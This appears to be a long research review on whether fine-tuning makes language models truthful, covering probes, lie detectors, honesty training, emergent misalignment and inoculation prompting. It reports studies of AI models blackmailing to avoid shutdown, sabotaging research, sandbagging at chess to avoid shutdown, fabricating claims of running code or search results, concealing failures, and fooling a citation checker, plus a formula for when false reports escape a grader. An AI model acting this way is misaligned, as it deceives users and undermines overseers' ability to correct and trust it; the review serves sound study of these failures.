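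A better test would change one belief at a time. Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to simple facts that the model knows well, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In one condition, they would give the model convincing new evidence about the fact while it still believes that its grader prefers the old answer. In the other, they would leave the evidence alone and teach the model that its grader prefers the false answer.

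| Change | A model that tries to say true things | A model that seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about the fact, grader prefers the old answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| New belief that the grader prefers the false answer | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |

If the share of true answers fell only from 95% to 93% when the model learned that its grader preferred the popular myth, that would be strong evidence for premise 3 on that subject, while a fall to 30% would be strong evidence against it.

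A grader's preference is evidence about what is true. A model that learns that medical examiners accept "yes" may reasonably start to doubt that the answer is "no", and it would then change its answer because it was trying to be right. Researchers could limit this by having the documents state plainly that the grader is mistaken. They would also need to check what the model represents as true, using a probe trained on cases where the true answer and the expected one differ, as Jayabahu's better probe was. If the probe still marks the old answer as true but the model now gives the other one, the model changed its answer to get approval.

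A third condition would remove the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker has nothing to guide it when no grader is present, so its behaviour there could be almost anything. A model that tries to say true things should answer as before whether or not it believes anyone will check. Many models will probably make claims that follow the evidence on most subjects and the grader on a few. The size of the gap on each subject would then show where premise 3 holds.

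## How far truthfulness carries to new questions

Fine-tuning data can cover only a small part of what people will ask a chatbot. Premise 4 is that a model that has learned to favour true answers on its training questions also favours them on other kinds of questions. Probes give some reason for hope, since they carried over well between plain factual subjects, though they did little better than chance on lies told to please a user. But probes only read a model's activations, whereas premise 4 is about its answers.

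### Weighting and pooling sources

One reason truthfulness might carry over to new questions is that a base model already responds to clues about whether it is continuing a medical review or a folk-remedy forum. Fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers mostly rewards answers that resemble medical reviews, textbooks and encyclopedias. Training can fit those rewards by making the model more likely to write like those sources on every subject they cover. A model trained on accurate answers about arthritis should therefore also answer questions about vitamins more accurately, even if no training question mentioned them.

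A model has usually been trained on many texts about a question, and its answer draws on all of them, so it needn't copy any one writer's mistakes. If 25 writers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if each writer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, so pooling their answers makes a common error worse.

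We can work out what this explanation predicts. Suppose that a tenth of the text on some question comes from the kinds of source that fine-tuning favoured, and that fine-tuning multiplied the weight of those sources by 20. They now have 2 units of weight against 0.9 for everything else, or about 69% of the total. With made-up accuracies, the weight on the true answer changes as follows:

| Situation | Favoured sources that are right | Other sources that are right | Weight on the true answer before | After |
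|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources exist | 95% | 40% | 46% | 78% |
| Nearly all sources are wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Favoured sources share an error | 5% | 40% | 37% | 16% |

If reliable sources exist, fine-tuning makes the model more accurate even on subjects it wasn't fine-tuned on. If nearly all sources are wrong, fine-tuning can't help, because there are no better sources to give weight to. If textbooks have copied a mistake from each other, fine-tuning makes the model less accurate.

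This explanation is partly speculative, because nobody fully understands how models answer questions. It fits some answers better than others. If a model immediately answers that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it almost certainly relied on what people have written rather than working through the proof. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, which can then differ from what most sources say. Models can also do sums that appear in no text.

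A model that worked this way would satisfy premise 4 wherever reliable sources exist. It would be following whether a claim resembles what reliable sources say, which is only a proxy for truth but matches it across a very wide range of subjects.

### A truthful character

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character a model tends to write as. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of authors and fictional characters, including careful scientists, salespeople and the scheming AIs of science fiction. Fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers makes the characters who would give them more probable, along with those characters' other habits, such as admitting ignorance. Researchers who proposed this in 2023 suggested that base models group together the writers who tend to be truthful, and found that fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful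 on other topics.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, use a similar idea to explain why some of Anthropic's models misbehaved in fictional scenarios. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model acts the way pre-training taught it to expect an AI to act in that kind of story. In a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the model's good behaviour was specific to the Claude character.

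Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the principles an AI should follow and then fine-tuned them. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different principles. This resembles the problem with training on myths, where the pairs alone don't determine which rule the model learns.

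The two explanations overlap, because reliable sources mostly have reliable authors. Both suggest that truthfulness should carry over between ordinary factual subjects. Neither can supply missing facts, so where nearly all sources are wrong, even an honest character will sincerely repeat the error. But they lead to different expectations in some cases:

| Case | If fine-tuning weights sources | If fine-tuning selects a character |
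|---|---|---|
| Training on admitting one's own dishonesty, then testing on history | Little change, since the training gives no sign of which sources are reliable | More truthful answers |
| Asking whether the model really ran a test it mentioned | Little benefit, since no source covers it | A more honest report |
| Asking about something few texts mention | A guess pooled from those few texts | "I don't know" more often |
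| Asking the same question of a different character | Much the same answer | Possibly a very different answer |

### Honesty training on censored models

Chinese developers train their open models to avoid certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or to make false statements about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they contain at least some of the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general honesty training makes such models truthful about subjects on which earlier training had taught them to say false things. It uses two of these models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

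GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for the final test. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions accurately, supplied more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Another model then scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted.

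None of the honesty training touched the censored subjects. In the dataset that worked best, the model has just answered a question, in some cases under instructions to deceive. The user asks whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to reply truthfully. The results, in percent except for the score, were:

| Measure | Qwen3-32B before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After | GPT-4.1 mini |
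|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 40.2 | 94.0 |
| Known facts mentioned | 44.9 | 55.4 | 14.1 | 52.3 | 82.0 |
| Answers that contradict a known fact | 36.6 | 32.9 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals | 6.4 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Honesty carried over only partly to new questions. The training closed about 18% of the gap in honesty score between the larger model and GPT-4.1 mini, and about 30% of the gap for the smaller model. Most of the gain came from the models giving more information. The smaller model mentioned almost four times as many facts and nearly stopped refusing, while the share of its answers containing a falsehood fell by only 8 percentage points. The larger model's drop in falsehoods was small enough to be noise.

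The models had practised admitting dishonesty and became more informative about history, which looks like good evidence for the character explanation. But their honesty scores also rose when Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers not designed to teach honesty. This could be because any further training weakens the censorship, but a control experiment counts against that explanation. The gain disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, wrote the answers to the same instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers, which a Western model wrote, had moved the Qwen models towards non-Chinese values.

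If so, Alpaca changed whose answers the models resembled, which fits either explanation. The comparison also uses only the 10 tuning questions. The honesty datasets, by contrast, generally worked better when the Qwen models had written the replies themselves than when Claude had, so their gain did not come from copying a Western model.

The models could also give more truthful answers without further training. Casademunt and colleagues wrote a prompt that looked like an analysis of a censored chatbot's reply and ended where an unbiased AI was about to speak. Qwen3-32B's honesty score rose from 42.8 to 62.9, more than honesty training had achieved. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, rose from 15.3 to 82.6. The prompt changed only the character, not the knowledge in the network. A defender of source weighting could reply that it also changed what kind of document the model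 was continuing.

Fine-tuning can make a model truthful on most subjects but untruthful on a few, and later honesty training on other subjects only partly corrects this, which is the important point for premise 4.

### Learning to recognise lies

The censored models were better at recognising false answers than at avoiding them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if they were another model's, it classified them as truthful or untruthful with 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. If fine-tuning could strengthen the ability to recognise false answers in general, a developer could train a model on a few kinds of lie and expect it to recognise other kinds.

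Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open models, in 12 settings that tempt a model to say something false. In one, a model playing chess learns that it will be permanently shut down if its rating passes a limit, then picks a worse move than it otherwise would and defends it. In another, a model follows a star that marks a wrong answer, then explains its choice without mentioning the star. To separate lies from mistakes, the researchers first asked many of the questions neutrally to record what the model believed. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels.

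The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer a single question, such as "Did you lie?", with A or B. They trained on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Neither more training nor combining several lie types in the training data helped.

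The transfer that did occur was between settings that looked alike. Training detectors on cases where a model denied that it could make pictures out of text characters helped with the chess cases, which also involve pretending to be incapable. Training them on factual lies didn't help with role-play, such as when a model speaks as a company's press officer. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like.

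Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which could hold in some cases:

- A model may have no access to why it gave an answer. If the part that writes the explanation never receives the information that the star mattered, no amount of training can teach the model to report it.
- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. An unsure model may agree with the user simply because of how the user phrased the question.
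- Role-play may change what a model represents as true, so that the press officer's statement isn't a lie by its own lights and the label is wrong.

The result is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears. The detectors answered questions about lying, and a model might favour true answers on new subjects without being able to recognise its own lies. The labels were also unreliable, which limits how well any detector could do on the new types. Still, the models were trained on thousands of examples marked as lies or truths, and they learned a separate pattern for each setting. The largest model tested, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, reached 0.98 to 0.99 from a prompt alone. Its general ability to recognise lies came from earlier training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether targeted fine-tuning would add anything.

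### Four preference methods on unfamiliar prompts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods of preference fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B: DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model. KTO needs only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no frozen copy of the model. All four started from the same supervised model and used the same general preference and safety data, none of it designed to teach truthfulness.

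Some test prompts came from the same source as the training data. The others were varied instructions from AlpacaEval, harder instructions with several steps, and Reddit posts to summarise. For most prompts, a larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For the summaries, a separate classifier checked for unsupported claims.

On AlpacaEval, the share of factually acceptable answers was 10 to 19 points lower than on familiar prompts for all four methods. This is easy to mistake for a failure of transfer, but the supervised model dropped by 13.5 points as well, so AlpacaEval is probably just harder, or has better reference answers. To see whether the benefit of preference training carried over, we can subtract the supervised model's results from those of each method:

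| Model | Familiar prompts | AlpacaEval | Multi-step instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Change with KTO | +5.7 | +6.4 | +10.0 | +4.7 |
| Change with DPO | +2.5 | +5.7 | +9.2 | +5.4 |
| Change with ORPO | +3.6 | +1.6 | +5.3 | +5.1 |
| Change with PPO | +3.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +4.7 |

With KTO and DPO, the benefit was mostly as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones, but with PPO it disappeared on two of the three unfamiliar prompt sets. Methods that perform equally well on familiar prompts can therefore differ on new ones.

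The differences are small, though, and the judge agreed with human annotators on only 78% of factual judgements. The table shows results for the more random of two sampling settings, and the advantage on summaries disappears at the other setting. The measure also isn't the percentage of answers that are true, because an answer can be as good as a weak reference and still contain errors.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

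The clearest comparison of narrow and broad training concerns conduct, not truthfulness. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime):

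| Training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its values and reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first dataset showed the AI turning down an opportunity much like the ones in the test, yet the rate fell by only 7 points. Adding the AI's reasons for its behaviour worked much better. The advice dataset matched the best of the others with about 1/28 as much text, even though the user faces the dilemma in its examples and the AI only gives advice.

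Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

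Kutasov and colleagues suggest that reasons work because they teach principles that apply beyond the example. They also found that the quality of the reasons matters. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Nobody has run the same comparison for truthfulness. A developer could train one model on bare correct answers and another on answers that also give the evidence, then test both on subjects far from the training data. I would expect a smaller difference than for misconduct, because a model can also write a convincing explanation for a false answer. A model that denies every myth would do this with the wombat question.

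Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the contents of the constitution in two forms, as documents and as chats in which the assistant states the same information. The models that learned from documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination. The researchers think that a chat containing facts new to the model may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about that topic. Fine-tuning on unknown facts seems to do similar harm.

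Teaching a model facts through documents doesn't always change its answers to questions further from the topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on closely related questions but not on loosely related ones or on practical tasks. Training on conversations in which people stated liberal or conservative beliefs did affect a practical task, though its effect on opinions was weaker for less closely related questions. Documents about the assistant's own character may have broader effects than documents about the world because the character is involved in every answer, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

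### How truthful current models are

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Their index runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Scores have since risen a great deal, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reaching 43 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

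The same leaderboard reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. With an index of 43, it must have answered about 24% wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it declined or answered only in part. From these figures we can calculate three quite different rates:

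| Measure | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of full answers given | 24 / (67 + 24) | about 26% |
| Hallucination rate on the leaderboard | 24 / (100 − 67) | about 73% |

The leaderboard's rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%.

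The other test is HalluHard, which covers long answers in conversation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and marks the whole answer. The rates, in percent, were:

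| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| With web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| With web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

These rates aren't comparable with the ones from AA-Omniscience. HalluHard divides by the number of claims a model makes and leaves out questions the model declines. It also checks whether a source supports each claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Its average mixes shares of claims with shares of whole answers. The models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

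With web search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on research questions that cited a missing or wrong source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% but was still 29.5%, so the model often found a real paper and then misdescribed it. Between 3 and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later in the conversation.

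Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material. They note that on long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web search. Source weighting predicts this pattern, in which truthfulness carries over to new questions where many good sources exist and fails where there are few.

They also ran a smaller test to help decide between the two explanations, asking 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as artworks in local galleries, and some about things they had invented. Models tended to decline the questions about invented things and guess at the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. A model that pooled whatever sources it had would behave this way, whereas an honest character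 should have admitted ignorance in both cases. However, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on the obscure questions, so the tendency to guess can change.

Neither test covers what models report about their own work, where there are no outside sources to weight. Casademunt and colleagues mention two cases of false reports. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks that it had not done. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results that it knew the user couldn't check.

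## Strange failures and what they show

People who try to tell the truth sometimes misremember a date or trust a bad source. Fine-tuned models also make stranger mistakes. A model may claim to have run a program when it had no way to run one, or reverse a document's meaning when summarising it. In the oddest cases, training on one narrow task changes a model's answers on many unrelated subjects.

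### Training on bad code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, while the trained version gave them 20% of the time. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and praised Nazi ideology.

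The researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that behaves against its developers' intentions, usually in a harmful way. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The models trained on insecure code also did much worse than the control models on TruthfulQA and were more willing to deceive.

Secure code in the same format had no such effect. Neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model learns the assistant's apparent intent in the examples as well as the content of its answers.

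Other researchers have found similar effects from wrong or reckless advice. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and training on wrong answers about law, careers and car maintenance also had broad effects. These datasets are the most relevant to truthfulness because they train a model to give false answers in one field, and its behavior then changes in others. The results are a bad sign for safety, but they give some support to premise 4. If training on false medical answers can make a model less truthful about history, training on true ones might make it more truthful there through the same mechanism.

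Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the data contain no claims. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed the instruction, kept about 15,000 sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them, which also became misaligned. Many of the sequences contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which might explain the result, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that numbers written by a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers filter out those with bad associations. So a developer who checked every statement in a dataset could still end up with a less truthful model.

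### How robust the effect is

The 20% figure comes from a few selected questions and the model that showed the effect well. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on a second set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

The effect also depends on the form of the question. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for answers in a code format, and the model trained on numbers gave the most misaligned answers when the question looked like its training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven. They could predict which questions the model would answer worse after the narrow training by looking at its activations on those questions beforehand.

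In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to erase such a model's misalignment almost at once, mostly because the answers in the good and bad datasets differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push the model back and forth between misalignment and good behaviour. They describe the whole phenomenon as much more brittle than earlier work implied.

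The results are also somewhat reassuring for developers whose data merely contain mistakes. When researchers mixed insecure code with good code, the broad effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Rater errors in a general preference dataset are far less common than that, and they rarely all point in one direction.

### Why a change to the whole model can be easier to learn

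A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, "give bad advice when the question is medical", or a broad one, "give bad advice". Both fit the training data equally well. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient. It also mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

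The researchers' earlier write-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that they got the narrow rule only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other fields. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and answered other questions normally.

A small calculation shows how a model can learn the broad rule rather than a narrow one even when nothing in the data favours it. Suppose training can adjust two parameters. The general parameter, $g$, makes bad advice more likely on every subject. Its effect is strong because the model read a lot by and about malicious people in pre-training. The medical parameter, $m$, affects only medical questions, and its effect is weak because few texts are by people who are malicious only about medicine. Let the log-odds of bad advice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, rise by $3g + m$ on medical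 questions and by $3g$ on all others. Raising the probability of bad medical advice from 5% to 96% requires the log-odds to rise by about 6.

Many settings would do this. If training finds the one with the smallest total change, $g^2 + m^2$, the solution is $g = 1.8$ and $m = 0.6$. The general dial then supplies 5.4 of the 6 units, so 90% of the change applies to every subject:

| Question | Chance of a bad answer before | After |
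|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5% | 96% |
| Other, fairly likely to go wrong | 1% | 69% |
| Other, unlikely to go wrong | 0.1% | 18% |
| Other, very unlikely to go wrong | 0.01% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but as in the experiments, the damage is broad and its severity depends on where the model stood on each question beforehand, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. A penalty on changes in other subjects amounts to holding $g$ at zero. The model can still reach 6 with the medical dial alone, but this takes a change more than three times as large.

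There is some evidence that models really contain something like the general dial. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature, which training on insecure code strengthened and which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other groups found directions in the activations that raise or lower misalignment when researchers add or subtract them. Fine-tuning for safety didn't create the effect, because a base model trained on insecure code also became misaligned. (This comparison is rough. The base model answered everything in code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a web application, where it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code.)

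Fine-tuning on true answers probably makes a model truthful even on subjects the training never covered, because learning to write like a reliable author is an easier change than learning to be reliable only on the training questions. By the same logic, further fine-tuning can reverse this change, and a few thousand examples may be enough.

### Training on wrong answers and on false documents

If training on falsehoods makes a model less truthful, it might do so by weakening the model's ability to distinguish true from false, or by changing only what the model reports. The evidence so far is limited.

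*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* compares two copies of each of five models, one fine-tuned on right answers to TruthfulQA's questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the copies' activations almost perfectly, and for four of the models this carried over to exam questions from MMLU. But probes could also detect whether a model had gone through this kind of fine-tuning, whatever data it used. When the researcher reworded the questions, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance. Steering along the direction that separated the copies gave no reliable evidence that it affects the answers, partly because pushes large enough to change anything also garbled the text. The near-perfect separation is therefore weak evidence about whether these models had acquired a general state of "answering falsely".

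In a different experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as fact. One set gave wrong instructions for baking cakes, such as putting frozen butter in the batter, and another described mathematics whose results depend on where you are. The researcher used a probe to estimate how strongly the model represented each of 40 plain statements as true. Half were falsehoods unrelated to the documents, such as Shakespeare having written *The Hunger Games*. Before fine-tuning, true statements averaged 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Afterward, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the false claim.

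Training on unusual material, whether or not it is false, may cause much of the damage to a model's ability to separate true statements from false ones. Training on ordinary mathematics problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, while training on two sets of everyday dialogue left it unchanged. The cake documents also had a fairly limited effect, raising the probe's estimate for the false claim from 0.09 to 0.47 but leaving its estimates for related claims nearly the same.

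Fine-tuning a model on wrong advice seems to have broader effects than fine-tuning it on false documents. This may be because a wrong answer in a chat is an example of how the assistant behaves, whereas an invented newspaper article about cakes is only evidence about cakes. Nobody appears to have tested this with the same falsehoods in both forms.

### Two ways to limit the spread

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a counterintuitive remedy. Before fine-tuning, they add to the training examples an instruction to show the trait they don't want. They remove the instruction when the model is in use.

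The simplest case uses school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these starts to answer everything in capitalised Spanish. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers new questions in English, though often still in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

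The same trick works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tests, and statements of odd taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The third dataset also causes some misalignment, even though its statements are harmless. In all three cases, the instruction greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task.

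Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model gives an answer in Spanish a probability of 0.001. The loss is 6.9, and the push that training gives towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − 0.001, or nearly 1. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss and the push both fall to about 0.05. The model can then fit the data without becoming any more likely to answer in Spanish in general.

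Tan and colleagues tested this in several ways. On insecure code, an instruction that described the hidden errors worked, but one with nearly the same wording that didn't mention errors failed. In another experiment, they first taught a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on one of these associations helped only after the model had learned it.

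An inoculated model can still become broadly misaligned if its instructions at the time of use include "You write insecure code", although that sentence appeared in no training example and doesn't ask for malice. Part of the behaviour seems to remain but appear only in response to a cue. A model can therefore pass every test of truthfulness under ordinary instructions and still give false answers under unusual ones.

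Concept ablation works on the model's activations instead of its instructions. Researchers first look for directions in the activations that training on the narrow task makes use of, and people inspect these to pick out the unwanted ones, such as directions that respond to text about crime or violence. They then fine-tune the model with those directions removed. If $u$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, every activation $h$ becomes

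$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, so the information in the first number is lost. Models trained this way on insecure code still wrote insecure code, but misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The researchers also tried tasks in which two rules fit the training examples, because a misleading cue always went with the right answer. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun, and the grammatically correct one always matched the stereotype about a profession. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to follow the cue, so when the researchers reversed it, accuracy was sometimes near 0%. Removing the cue's direction during training raised accuracy to near 100% in some cases, with no new examples. In principle, a developer could do the same for the rule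 "deny what sounds like a myth".

The method requires someone to recognise the proxy among the model's activations, which can be difficult. It failed on a task with two similar points of grammar because the researchers couldn't find a separate direction for each. "True" and "what reliable sources would write" are probably at least as hard to separate. Removing one proxy also doesn't ensure that the model learns truth, since it may learn another proxy instead.

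### False accounts of the model's own actions

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research group, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when asked for results that required a computer, although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it wrote that it had used a laptop outside the chat. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave a number that it claimed to have tested. After the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error.

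A model's false claims about how it got an answer can look like lies, but the model may lack the information it would need to give a true report. Transluce noted that o3 can no longer see its private reasoning from earlier turns when the user asks a follow-up question. If the user asks how it got an answer, it has no record of what it did and fills in what a person with a laptop would have said. Even within a single answer, a model's account of its method can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

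OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 are harder to explain this way. They describe six kinds of misaligned behaviour from the previous six months, all in unreleased or internal research models. According to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), during training some instances of a model called 5.6 Sol included directives to invent information in order to conceal failures from the user. Such a directive only makes sense if something in the model registers the failure. The model would then satisfy premise 2 on this point, and would use what it represents to deceive, as a liar does. In another incident, an agent uploaded files to the internet so that it could cite them, and those citations would pass a checker that tests only whether a cited source exists.

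Training can reward this kind of report, by the same arithmetic that makes guessing pay. If admitting failure earns 0, a false claim of success that the grader believes earns 1, and one that the grader catches costs $L$ points, then lying pays whenever the share of false claims that the grader catches, $c$, is low enough:

$$c < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, false reports raise a model's expected reward if the grader catches fewer than one in four of them. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is one in ten. A grader can check a date against a reference text, but to check whether a model ran a test, the grader has to look at the record of what the model did. If it reads only the final message, the fraction of false reports it catches, $c$, may be close to zero.

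### Summaries that reverse the source

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a failure in an ordinary task, summarizing a document. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of a report on a large research project. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim that models accept and the other made the opposite claim. The researchers asked 22 models and training stages to summarize each document. A summary was acceptable if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate note that the claim was wrong.

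All the models wrote acceptable summaries more often for documents they agreed with than for documents they disagreed with. The gap, which measures how far a model's own view distorts its account of the source, ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave acceptable summaries of only 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. The gap was wider for larger models, at 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 for the version with 70 billion. It nearly disappeared on political, moral and open scientific questions, where models have no firm view.

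Intermediate versions of the Tulu 3 models, an open family, show where the change happens. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model on documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims:

| Stage of training | Claim reported as written | Claim weakened by hedging | Claim silently reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 90.9% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 36.3% | 4.9% | 46.9% |

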